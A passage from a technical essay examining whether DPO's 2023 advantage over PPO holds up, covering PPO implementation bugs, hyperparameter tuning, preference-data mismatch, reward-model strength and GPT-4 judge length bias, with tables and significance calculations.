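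The human study in the DPO paper offers a rough check on the strength of the 2023 PPO model, because it also included the SFT model that both DPO and PPO started from. Raters preferred PPO's summary to the SFT model's in 57% of 122 judgments. Havrilla and colleagues, also using human annotators, report that their six-billion-parameter PPO model beat its own SFT baseline more than 70% of the time. With 122 judgments the standard error is about 4.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the raters, instructions and sampling all differed, and GPT-4 preferred PPO to the SFT model 68% of the time with the prompt Rafailov and colleagues used for their main results. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the PPO baseline was substandard.

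#### DPO's own setting

Rafailov and colleagues published their DPO settings, which by default were a $\beta$ of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 0.000001. For TL;DR they changed only $\beta$, to 0.5. That is compatible with their remark that they did not meaningfully tune $\beta$, since trying one other value involves little tuning, but they don't explain how they chose 0.5.

The change in $\beta$ matters. DPO fits a label with 90% confidence when $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios reaches $\log 9$, or about 2.2. The log ratios therefore have to differ by about 22 at $\beta=0.1$, but only by about 4.4 at $\beta=0.5$. The larger value keeps the model much closer to the SFT model, which seems sensible for a task that the SFT model already does fairly well.

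Suppose two values of $\beta$ are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of two points. Reporting only the better result would then add about one point on average. This would explain only part of DPO's four-point lead over PPO, and PPO may have benefited from similar choices.

### How PPO fails quietly

A poor choice of $\beta$ makes DPO somewhat worse. PPO can go wrong in many more ways, and in most of them the program keeps running and the reward may even rise. Huang and colleagues went through these problems while reproducing OpenAI's TL;DR work, and several of the details they describe are easy to miss.

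Many training scripts use dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each pass to reduce overfitting. PPO's probability ratio $\rho$ should be exactly 1 before the first update on a batch, but with dropout on, two passes through identical weights give different probabilities. If a token had a probability of 0.40 when sampled and gets 0.50 on the next pass, the ratio is 1.25. This exceeds the clipping limit of 1.2, so if the token has a positive advantage, it contributes nothing to the update, even though the weights haven't changed. The estimate of the KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off everywhere.

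Texts in a batch need the same length, so training scripts fill up the short ones with a padding token. Scripts often reuse the end-of-text token for this. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so it then also ignores the token that marks the real end of each summary, and the model never learns to stop. In PPO, where an answer without an end token gets a fixed score of −1, most answers would then get the same score regardless of quality, and the model would have little to learn from.

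A reward model produces a number at every token, but in the setup of Huang and colleagues only the number at the end token is meaningful. Their code finds it by locating the first padding token and stepping back one place. If the padding and end tokens are the same, this lands on the last word or punctuation mark instead. In one of their examples, a summary ending in "leave me alone?" has a reward of 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 at the question mark and −1.83 at "alone". Reading the reward one token early cuts it by more than half, and reading it two tokens early makes a good summary look bad.

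Bradley–Terry fixes only the differences between scores, so a reward model's typical score could be −5 or +5. If it is −5 and unfinished summaries get a fixed score of −1, an unfinished summary scores higher than nearly every finished one, and PPO learns never to end a summary. Huang and colleagues prevented this by shifting the scores so that human-written summaries average zero.

The open tutorials of the time did several of these things differently. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a guide to training GPT-J on TL;DR with trlX, reuses the end-of-text token as padding in its reward model. Its code averages the loss over all positions from the first token at which two summaries differ to the end of the longer one, so the shorter summary's final score comes from a position in its padding. The tutorial starts the value model from the SFT model, whereas Huang and colleagues start it from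 the reward model to get better updates early on. It also subtracts the score of the human-written summary of the same post from each reward, which is a one-sample estimate of the $\beta\log Z(x)$ term that makes PPO noisy. This is reasonable, but a single odd reference summary distorts every reward for its post. There is no evidence that the PPO model of Rafailov and colleagues came from this code, but somebody following public instructions could easily have ended up with a different and perhaps weaker PPO than the one Huang and colleagues later got to work.

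Some implementation details made little difference. Padding prompts on the left instead of the right changed the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by about 0.0005. Dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, an optional step, lowered the win rate, but mainly because the summaries were shorter. At equal length, the models with and without this step performed about the same.

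#### Results by model size

Huang and colleagues trained four PPO models at each of three sizes, with different random seeds and a single learning rate throughout. When GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, it chose those of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

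Two of the four one-billion-parameter runs failed, with win rates below 20%, even though all four used the same code and settings. A researcher who trained only one PPO model of that size as a baseline would have had roughly even odds of getting a broken one. The larger models were more dependable, even without a sweep over learning rates. This suggests that, at least on this task, PPO needs careful code more than a long search for settings.

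The win rate of nearly 80% here can't be compared directly with the 57% that PPO scored in 2023 with a model of similar size. The newer experiments used a different judge with a modified prompt and a different base model, and the 80% is the best of several runs. They also measured win rates only for SFT and PPO models, so they don't show how DPO would have done under the same conditions.

### What three changes did for PPO

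Xu and colleagues tested the tuning explanation more directly. They began with a PPO setup that used batches of 64 answers and added three techniques one at a time.

The first addition, advantage normalization, subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Without it, the size of each update depends on the scale of the rewards.

Next they enlarged the batches, which matters most when good answers are rare. In their programming tasks, a program scored 10 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. If one program in a hundred passes, a batch of 64 contains no passing program 53% of the time, and the model learns nothing about what works. With 512 programs, their default, this happens less than 1% of the time.

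Finally, PPO's reference model was a moving average of the trained model's weights. The KL penalty then limited sudden changes without keeping the model close to its starting point throughout training. DPO's reference model stayed fixed, so PPO departed from the objective that the two methods share in theory.

The table gives their results. For APPS and CodeContest, which are collections of competitive programming problems, the figures are the percentages solved within the stated number of attempts. The dialogue row is the average score from a reward model that was not used in training.

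| | SFT model | Baseline PPO | + advantage normalization | + large batches | + moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue reward | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.718 |
| APPS introductory (5 attempts) | 38.6 | 18.0 | 38.1 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| APPS interview (5 attempts) | 10.1 | 2.4 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 18.0 |
| APPS competition (5 attempts) | 3.9 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| CodeContest (10 attempts) | 0.9 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
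| CodeContest (100 attempts) | 4.3 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| CodeContest (1,000 attempts) | 12.0 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 19.6 | 21.4 |

With all three techniques, PPO solved 44.4% of the introductory APPS problems, against 38.6% for the SFT model. Baseline PPO solved fewer than half as many as the SFT model, so someone who tested only that version would have concluded that PPO damages coding ability. Adding advantage normalization recovered nearly all of the loss. Tuned PPO also did better than DPO on code.

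Some of the smaller changes in score mean little. The CodeContest percentages are all consistent with a set of 117 problems, so the drop from 6.8% to 5.1% with larger batches amounts to two problems. Because Xu and colleagues added the techniques in a fixed order, the table also doesn't show what large batches would have done without normalization.

Only the dialogue row bears on the 2023 comparison, and it shows little gain from tuning. The three techniques together raised PPO's reward from 0.706 to 0.718, while DPO scored 0.611. Baseline PPO, even with small batches, therefore already led DPO by 0.095, about nine tenths of the final 0.107 lead. The last technique added 0.002, less than the difference between two figures that Xu and colleagues report for the same DPO setup, 0.611 and 0.615.

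One plausible reason is that a learned reward model gives every answer a graded score, so even a small batch shows which answers are better. Summarization is like dialogue in this respect. If so, leaving out these techniques would not have hurt the 2023 PPO model much on TL;DR. The trlX recipe also already included batches of at least 128 and normalized advantages. A bug of the kind Huang and colleagues describe, or a poor reward model, would more likely explain any underperformance by PPO.

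Xu and colleagues closed much of the dialogue gap by running DPO in rounds, on new answers that the model generated and a reward model labelled. This version scored 0.678, making up 0.067 of the 0.107 gap between offline DPO and the best PPO. The gain from changing DPO's data was several times as large as PPO's gain from the three techniques.

### How large was PPO's lead in dialogue?

GPT-4 compared answers from PPO and DPO on only 100 prompts, preferring PPO on 42 and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. It judged each pair twice with the order of the answers swapped, and Xu and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the verdicts disagreed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 72 decided pairs would come up about one time in five.

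Human raters, four for each pair, also preferred PPO, choosing it 45% of the time and DPO 29%, with the rest tied. They agreed with GPT-4 in only 60% of cases, so their result does not simply duplicate GPT-4's. Together with the reward scores, the two results make it likely that this PPO model was better than this DPO model, though by how much is uncertain. PPO had a smaller lead over the version of DPO trained in rounds, with 36 wins to 28 when GPT-4 was the judge and 38% to 33% with human raters.

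### How hard did Xu and colleagues tune DPO?

Xu and colleagues set out to show what PPO can do, so they may have tuned DPO less carefully, the reverse of the suspicion about the 2023 baselines. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate at 0.000001, tried several batch sizes and reported the best result. On dialogue, they trained DPO for two epochs. They trained PPO for five epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, but they describe no such selection for DPO. They also spent much of the paper looking for techniques that improve PPO, while their work on DPO mostly concerned its data.

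They did vary $\beta$ for both methods, with these dialogue rewards:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |

PPO's worst result is better than DPO's best, so an unlucky choice of $\beta$ within this range can't explain the gap. PPO is also more sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO, losing 0.089 when $\beta$ goes from 0.1 to 0.2.

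The results for $\beta=0$ fit poorly with the paper's explanation that the KL penalty is what makes PPO safer than DPO. With no penalty, PPO scored only 0.013 lower than with the default setting and stayed far ahead of DPO. Clipping and the choice of checkpoint may have kept the model close to the reference model instead. On this task, at least, the penalty doesn't seem to be the main reason PPO did better.

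The learning rate remains the obvious gap in their tuning of DPO, and more recent work suggests that it can matter a great deal. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained both methods on UltraFeedback and chose settings and checkpoints for both on held-out data. Their learning rates for DPO were 0.0000005 for Pythia-2.8B, 0.00001 for Llama3-8B and 0.00005 for Qwen3-1.7B, a hundredfold range, though the batch sizes also differed. For PPO the range was only fourfold, from 0.0000005 to 0.000002. DPO has fewer settings than PPO, but they may need adjusting for each model, so using one fixed learning rate is weak evidence that DPO was at its best. The 2023 paper has the same weakness because it used a single default rate. If that rate was wrong for TL;DR, DPO's true lead over the PPO baseline was larger than four points.

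Held-out selection is fairer than the procedure either of the earlier papers followed throughout. It still doesn't settle how DPO compares with PPO, because Wang and colleagues were comparing each method with a modified version of itself. They trained DPO on UltraFeedback's preference pairs, but for PPO they used only the dataset's prompts and scored the responses with ready-made reward models. A difference between their DPO and PPO models could therefore come from the feedback, even if both methods were tuned equally well.

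## Did both methods get comparable data and reward models?

Careful tuning doesn't make a comparison fair if the two methods learn from different material.

Four differences in the data and reward models can bias a comparison of DPO with PPO. Preference pairs from a model other than the one being trained usually hurt DPO more than PPO, because DPO then learns from text that the trained model would rarely write. PPO trains on its own samples, although its reward model still has to score answers unlike those in the pairs. A weak reward model hurts PPO but doesn't affect DPO. Only PPO can benefit from extra unlabeled prompts, since DPO can't use a prompt without a pair of answers. Unequal numbers of training examples can favor either method, because both too many and too few passes over the data hurt performance.

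Here is how DPO's two 2023 experiments on human preferences stood in each respect:

| Difference | Usually favors | TL;DR | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from another model | PPO | Yes, from a similarly trained SFT model | Yes, from a large unknown model |
| Weak reward model | DPO | Possible | Possible, and it would have limited best-of-128 |
| Extra unlabeled prompts | PPO | Yes | No working PPO run |
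| Unequal training examples | Either | Unknown | No working PPO run |

On TL;DR, DPO still performed better even though the two differences we know of both favored PPO. Any unfair advantage DPO got from the data must have come from the reward model or the amount of training. The DPO paper gives neither the size nor the accuracy of the TL;DR reward model.

The movie-review experiment was the cleanest of the three. DPO's developers sampled four continuations from the SFT model for each of 25,000 review openings and labeled all six pairs with the true reward. One version of PPO also trained directly on that reward, so neither mismatched pairs nor a weak reward model can explain DPO's lead there.

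### Pairs from another model

Xu and colleagues tested DPO's sensitivity to the source of its preference pairs on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 questions with two answers each. Its labels show which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues combined these labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer answer otherwise.

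They started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Two scoring models that were released with SafeRLHF and not used in training then rated the results. Helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

| Model | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca SFT model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
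| DPO after more fine-tuning on SafeRLHF | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after more fine-tuning on SafeRLHF | 99.6% | +4.47 |

The extra fine-tuning brought the starting model closer to the text in the pairs, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16.4 points. PPO was almost perfectly safe from either starting model. It seems clear that the mismatch hurt DPO far more than PPO.

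But the extra fine-tuning used only safe answers, so it also taught safety directly. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues list a Llama 2 SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1% but don't say which one it is. If it is the one with the extra fine-tuning, then 10.5 of the 16.4 points came from the fine-tuning. In that case, DPO added 13.8 points to the Alpaca model and 19.7 to the better-matched one, a difference of only 5.9 points.

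The 55.4% result also comes from running DPO in a way its developers had advised against. They recommended sampling the pairs from the reference model or, if that was impossible, first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, as they did in their dialogue experiment. The 71.8% run is closer to what they intended, but it still fell well short of PPO.

Iterative DPO removes the mismatch by training in rounds on the model's own answers. These fresh pairs closed the safety gap, with safety reaching 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, but helpfulness stayed near −3 throughout, more than four points below PPO.

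#### Filtering the pairs

Another problem with the paper's headline comparison on SafeRLHF is that it seems to use different training data for each method. DPO's scores of 95.8% for safety and −2.86 for helpfulness match its run on data from which Xu and colleagues had removed every pair with two safe or two unsafe answers. PPO's scores match its run on the full data.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues also trained PPO on the filtered pairs. Its safety rate was 94.9% and its helpfulness −8.04, so DPO did better on both measures. Every remaining pair contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the reward model can learn only about safety. Refusing to answer is always safe, and PPO's model often refused. DPO also had an advantage in this test because its runs started from the model with extra fine-tuning, while PPO's apparently did not. When they removed only the pairs with two unsafe answers,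 PPO again did better, with a safety rate of 92.6% and helpfulness of +5.88, compared with 80.8% and +2.46 for DPO.

The choice of which pairs to keep can therefore reverse the ranking of DPO and PPO. Bad data can also hurt PPO. On the HH dialogue data, training on one subset instead of the whole dataset cut PPO's gain in reward over the SFT model from 0.186 to 0.070, and DPO's from 0.083 to 0.012.

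The mismatch was more extreme in programming. A Code Llama 13B model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of APPS problems within five attempts if it had not first been fine-tuned on the task, and 12.8% if it had. With PPO, which could train directly on the test results, the corresponding figures were 13.8% and 15.1%.

#### Why DPO depends on the answers in the pairs

Some theory helps here. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, assume that the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

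$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose one answer is twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones, and another is equally common in both. DPO multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by 4 at $\beta=0.5$ and by 1,024 at $\beta=0.1$. For an answer that appears in neither group, the ratio of preferred to rejected frequency is zero divided by zero, so the pairs don't determine its probability.

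Pan and colleagues also present a theorem that a DPO training step doesn't change the probability of a good answer missing from its data. This can't be exactly right for a real network, which shares weights between answers, but DPO does lack a direct way to promote such an answer.

They conclude that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. In their experiments, better preferred answers consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. Ivison and colleagues found otherwise with UltraFeedback data. They made three sets of 10,000 pairs from the answers of strong, middling and weak models, and DPO's average scores after training on them were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. Preferred answers from models such as GPT-4 were no more useful than those from much weaker models. These conflicting results make it hard to estimate how much DPO lost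 on TL;DR by learning from another model's summaries, though the loss was probably small because the two models were so similar.

### The mix of comparisons

DPO's result can depend on how often each pair of answers appears in the data, even when every answer appears. The three-answer example of Gopalan and colleagues shows this with noiseless labels. The answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and their probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. The average reward is 2 at the starting point, $\theta=0$.

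Take $\beta=1$ and unlimited labels. DPO tries to match the differences in implicit reward to the differences in true reward:

- First answer against third: the implicit difference is $\theta$ and the true one is 1, so the best fit is $\theta=1$.
- First against second: the implicit difference is $2\theta$ and the true one is −1, so the best fit is $\theta=-0.5$.
- Second against third: the implicit difference is $-\theta$ and the true one is 2, so the best fit is $\theta=-2$.

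No single $\theta$ fits all three. DPO settles on a compromise, and the more often a pair occurs, the more it counts.

| Comparisons in the data | $\theta$ after DPO | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all first against second | −0.50 | 2.20 |
| One third of each kind | −0.43 | 2.17 |
| 90% first against third, 5% of each other kind | 0.60 | 1.87 |
| Almost all first against third | 1.00 | 1.85 |

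Every row has the same answers, rewards and judges, and differs only in which answers are compared. That choice determines whether DPO improves the model or makes it worse. If the other two kinds of comparison are equally common, the average reward falls once first-against-third comparisons exceed about 65% of the data.

A reward model with a separate score for each answer can fit all three differences at once, so with enough labels of every kind, their mix doesn't affect the fit. Reinforcement learning on those scores would move $\theta$ to about −1 and raise the average reward to 2.42. This advantage comes from the reward model's flexibility. PPO would make the same error if the reward model's scores had to follow the same one-number pattern.

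People who build preference datasets make this sort of choice all the time, for example when they decide whether to use every pair among four answers, as in the movie-review experiment, or only one pair, as for Zephyr. A language model has billions of weights, so it is far less constrained than the model in the example, and the effect may be much smaller in practice. Gopalan and colleagues offer some evidence that the constraint still matters. They added adjustable offsets to DPO's implicit rewards, which let DPO fit the labels without distorting the model. Llama 3.1 8B, trained this way on UltraFeedback, answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before either kind of training. But they didn't vary the mix of pairs in that experiment, so we can't tell how much of DPO's shortfall the mix caused.

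### The same pairs for both methods

Ivison and colleagues ran the comparison that the 2023 results lacked. They started every run from TÜLU 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. For each dataset, DPO trained on the pairs directly. PPO's reward model, which was also built on TÜLU 2 13B and so was as large as the language model, trained on the same pairs. PPO then sampled answers only to prompts from that dataset. Extra prompts or labels therefore can't explain any difference between the two methods' results.

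PPO had a higher average than DPO over 11 benchmarks on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. Its lead ranged from 0.1 points on HH to 1.2 on both UltraFeedback and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. PPO's largest gains over DPO were in coding, safety and reasoning, but it did worse in truthfulness.

Ivison and colleagues report PPO's 0.7-point lead as statistically significant, and a paired test on the five differences gives a probability of about 0.04 that equally good methods would differ this much by chance. Individual scores are less stable, since the paper gives PPO's average on UltraFeedback as 62.2 in one place and 61.7 for the same setup in another. With the lower figure, the overall lead would be 0.6 points and would still pass the test. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, at least for this model and these benchmarks.

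The choice of datasets may have helped DPO slightly. Ivison and colleagues first ran DPO on 14 datasets, then picked most of the five for the comparison because DPO had done well on them. They also tuned settings for both methods in pilot runs on HH and UltraFeedback.

DPO and PPO trained on different numbers of examples. DPO made three passes over the pairs, while PPO made one pass over the prompts. More passes didn't help PPO and sometimes made training collapse, so requiring equal numbers of passes would have put PPO at a disadvantage. In the SafeRLHF experiment, however, PPO made five passes and DPO made two.

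PPO's lead was small compared with the effect of the data. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 54.7 on the Chatbot Arena data to 61.0 on UltraFeedback, a difference nine times as large as PPO's average lead. DPO on UltraFeedback also beat PPO on each of the other four datasets. A study could therefore easily find either method ahead if it gave that method better preference pairs.

### Would a better reward model have helped PPO?

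If a weak reward model held PPO back in 2023, a stronger one should improve it noticeably. Ivison and colleagues tried to strengthen theirs by increasing its size from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters and by adding training data. They trained each size once on UltraFeedback alone and once on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets.

They tested each reward model on RewardBench, which checks whether the model scores the better of two answers higher. They also tested it by using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. Then they used each reward model in PPO.

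| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

PPO's GSM8K score rose by five points with the larger UltraFeedback reward model, but its overall average rose by only 0.6. The math gain accounts for about 0.4 of that, because GSM8K is one of two reasoning tests and reasoning is one of six categories in the average. The larger reward model made little difference on the other tests.

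Best-of-16 improved by more than four points with the same change, though on a smaller set of tests, so PPO seems to have gained only part of the benefit available from the better reward model. Ivison and colleagues also lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 for the larger reward models, so the size of the reward model wasn't the only change. They had also tried lower values with the small reward model, but overall results got worse.

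RewardBench scores predicted PPO's performance poorly. The small reward model trained on the mixture scored by far the highest, yet PPO did worse with it than with the lowest-scoring one. So even if DPO's developers had published the accuracy of their TL;DR reward model, we might not have been able to tell from it whether that model was good enough for PPO.

Given these results, a modestly undersized reward model is unlikely to explain a large PPO deficit. The results don't rule out a very bad reward model as the cause, because even the weakest of the four was good enough for a PPO run to beat DPO. DPO did win when Shi and colleagues deliberately degraded a reward model. However, the gap on TL;DR was four points in win rate, which isn't a large deficit.

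#### Extra prompts

PPO's extra Reddit posts may have helped it less than one might expect. Ivison and colleagues added math and coding prompts to those from UltraFeedback while keeping the total at 60,908 prompts. The overall average score fell slightly with all four reward models. With a Llama 3 8B model and the 70-billion-parameter reward model, it fell from 65.8 to 58.9.

Prompts helped when they closely matched the test and the reward model was strong. PPO raised the GSM8K score from the SFT model's 46% to 62% when it used prompts from GSM8K's own training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But the small UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. TL;DR is closer to the GSM8K case because the extra posts came from the same source as the test posts, so PPO probably gained something from them if its reward model was sound.

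### What should "the same information" mean?

Ivison and colleagues held the labeled data equal, but PPO also trained on tens of thousands of sampled answers that DPO did not use, each scored by the reward model. Those scores add no human judgments, as Tang and colleagues pointed out, although some would call the extra training data an unfair advantage.

Explicit reward models may still make better use of the available judgments. When Shi and colleagues trained on scarce data, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward, even though both fitted at least 85% of the training pairs. Swamy and colleagues similarly explain the benefit of online training by arguing that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Online DPO's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points above offline DPO's as they cut the TL;DR data to smaller and smaller fractions. If their explanation is right,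 the gap should vanish with unlimited pairs, but the full dataset is evidently far too small for that.

If the question is which method gets the most out of a fixed set of labels, this is an advantage of training a reward model, not a confound. Compensating DPO for it would then remove part of the difference the comparison is meant to measure.

The 70-billion-parameter reward model makes a fair comparison harder. It was trained on no more labels than the small one, but it was built from a much larger language model and retained that model's knowledge of mathematics, which DPO had no access to. Using the large reward model to label new pairs for DPO could have provided some of this knowledge. Without such a run, we can't attribute the five extra points on GSM8K to PPO as an algorithm. PPO's lead of 0.7 points doesn't have this problem, because it comes from reward models of the same size as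 the language model.

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, propose a stricter standard. Their method uses a reward model to score several candidate answers, calculates how probable each should become, and trains the language model towards those probabilities. On UltraFeedback, a 410-million-parameter model trained this way ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, against 52.4% with DPO. But they say that DPO is not a "same-information" baseline for a method that has a reward model. They think a fair match would be PPO with the same reward model, prompts and number of generated answers, but they haven't yet run that comparison.

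Their standard would exclude offline DPO from the comparison with PPO. PPO would instead be compared with online DPO, with the same reward model and sampling budget for both. The iterative DPO of Xu and colleagues comes closer to this than anything in the 2023 experiments, but they didn't match the budgets. For APPS, they made DPO's pairs from five sampled programs per problem, while PPO sampled new programs for up to 16 passes over the problems.

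Such a match would isolate the training algorithm, but it would be less useful for choosing a method because it leaves out how much less time offline DPO takes. On UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues needed nine hours for DPO and three days for PPO, plus ten hours for PPO's reward model. Anyone with a fixed budget could spend the savings on better preference data, which in their experiments could improve performance several times as much as switching to PPO.

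## Did GPT-4 judges reward length?

A biased judge makes a comparison unfair even when the data are equal and the tuning is careful. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they wrote a second prompt and compared GPT-4's judgments under both prompts with those of human raters.

### The check against human raters

The main comparison used 150 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with one summary in each pair from DPO at temperature 0.25 and the other from PPO at temperature 0. With the simple prompt, Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the most important points. In the concise prompt, they also asked for no irrelevant details and added that "a good summary is both precise and concise". They showed GPT-4 the summaries in random order and had it write a one-sentence comparison before choosing.

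They also compared the same PPO summaries with summaries from the SFT model and from PPO at temperature 1. Each column below shows the named model's win rate against PPO at temperature 0.

| | DPO | SFT model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
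| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement, people and simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, people and concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | – | 87% |

PPO beat DPO when GPT-4 judged with the simple prompt, but DPO beat PPO with the concise one. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main TL;DR results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. Across the three comparisons, its win rates differed from the human ones by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the simple prompt.

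Rafailov and colleagues' choice of the concise prompt was reasonable, but the case for it is weaker than the win rates suggest. On the DPO pairs, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgments slightly more often with the simple prompt. The concise prompt came closer to the overall human win rate because its errors in the two directions more nearly cancelled out. The human raters had also answered the simple prompt's question, which didn't mention concision.

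Some of the agreement between judges would occur by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two people who each reject PPO's temperature-1 summaries 83% of the time would agree on 72% of pairs by luck, so 87% agreement is less impressive than it looks. On the DPO pairs, kappa works out at 0.28 between two people, 0.41 between people and GPT-4 with the simple prompt, and 0.33 between people and GPT-4 with the concise prompt. People often disagreed about which of these summaries was better, which would be expected if the two models were close in quality.

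The 25 raters were volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, and mostly computer scientists. Each judged 25 pairs. Rafailov and colleagues excluded one rater who finished too late, and the roughly 1% of answers in which raters said they couldn't tell.

### Which of the three figures differ from 50%?

With one GPT-4 verdict on each of 150 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/150}$, or about 4.1 percentage points.

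The human figure takes more work because two people judged most of the pairs, and a second opinion on the same pair adds less information than an opinion on a new one. Let $p=0.58$ be the chance that a judgment favors DPO. Two unrelated judgments would match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2=0.513$. The raters matched 65% of the time, so the correlation between two judgments of the same pair is

$$\rho=\frac{0.65-0.513}{2p(1-p)}\approx 0.28.$$

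With 272 judgments on 150 pairs, about 122 pairs had two. The standard error of the human win rate is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,(272+2\cdot 122\,\rho)}}{272}\approx 0.033.$$

| Judge | DPO's win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 4.1 points | 39% to 55% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 4.1 points | 46% to 62% |
| People | 58% | 3.3 points | 51% to 65% |

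Only the human result differs significantly from 50%. If the two models were equally good, a human result at least this far from 50% would occur about one time in fifty. Neither GPT-4 result is evidence that one model was better.

Even the human result is less certain than it looks in the table, because the calculation treats the raters as interchangeable. The DPO comparison had 275 judgments before Rafailov and colleagues removed the ties, which is what eleven people would produce at 25 each. If eleven people did make all of them, differences in their tastes would add to the uncertainty. For example, if their individual rates of choosing DPO had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would rise to about 4.5 points and the interval would just include 50%.

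### Which model wrote the longer summaries?

The disagreements between people and GPT-4 are more informative than GPT-4's win rates. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 disagreed with about 82 of the 272 human judgments on the DPO pairs. DPO's win rate was 11 points higher with people, so the person must have chosen DPO in about 56 of those cases and PPO in about 26. That split is too uneven to be chance, even allowing for each GPT-4 verdict usually counting twice, so GPT-4 with this prompt chose this PPO model more often than people did.

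GPT-4 also favored PPO more than people did in the SFT comparison, and the concise prompt didn't remove the difference. With that prompt, the disagreements split about 20 to 6 toward cases where people preferred the SFT model and GPT-4 preferred PPO.

If the cause was GPT-4's preference for long and repetitive summaries, its bias helped PPO here and hurt DPO, which is the opposite of the usual suspicion that DPO won by writing more. This explanation requires PPO's summaries to have been longer on average than DPO's, but Rafailov and colleagues don't report average lengths. In the three pairs of summaries they print, PPO's are 48, 39 and 36 words long and DPO's are 33, 22 and 39. The longest repeats the question of how to make the writer's parents happy after university. Three examples can't establish an average, especially since GPT-4 chose DPO in all three, but they fit this explanation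 better than the usual one.

The difference in temperature may also have contributed. A model sampled at temperature 0 can easily start repeating itself, and sampling DPO at 0.25 made this somewhat less likely.

For dialogue, by contrast, Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful, with no request for concision, and compared DPO's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Two of the four DPO answers printed in the paper ran until they hit the length limit. GPT-4 chose one of these, a long passage about the civil rights movement, over a short reply asking what the user wanted to write about.

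GPT-4 didn't always prefer the longer answer, though. When a user asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model correctly answered nine but then invented an "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's answer was just "11". GPT-4 chose 11 and called it accurate.

### Why DPO's answers get longer

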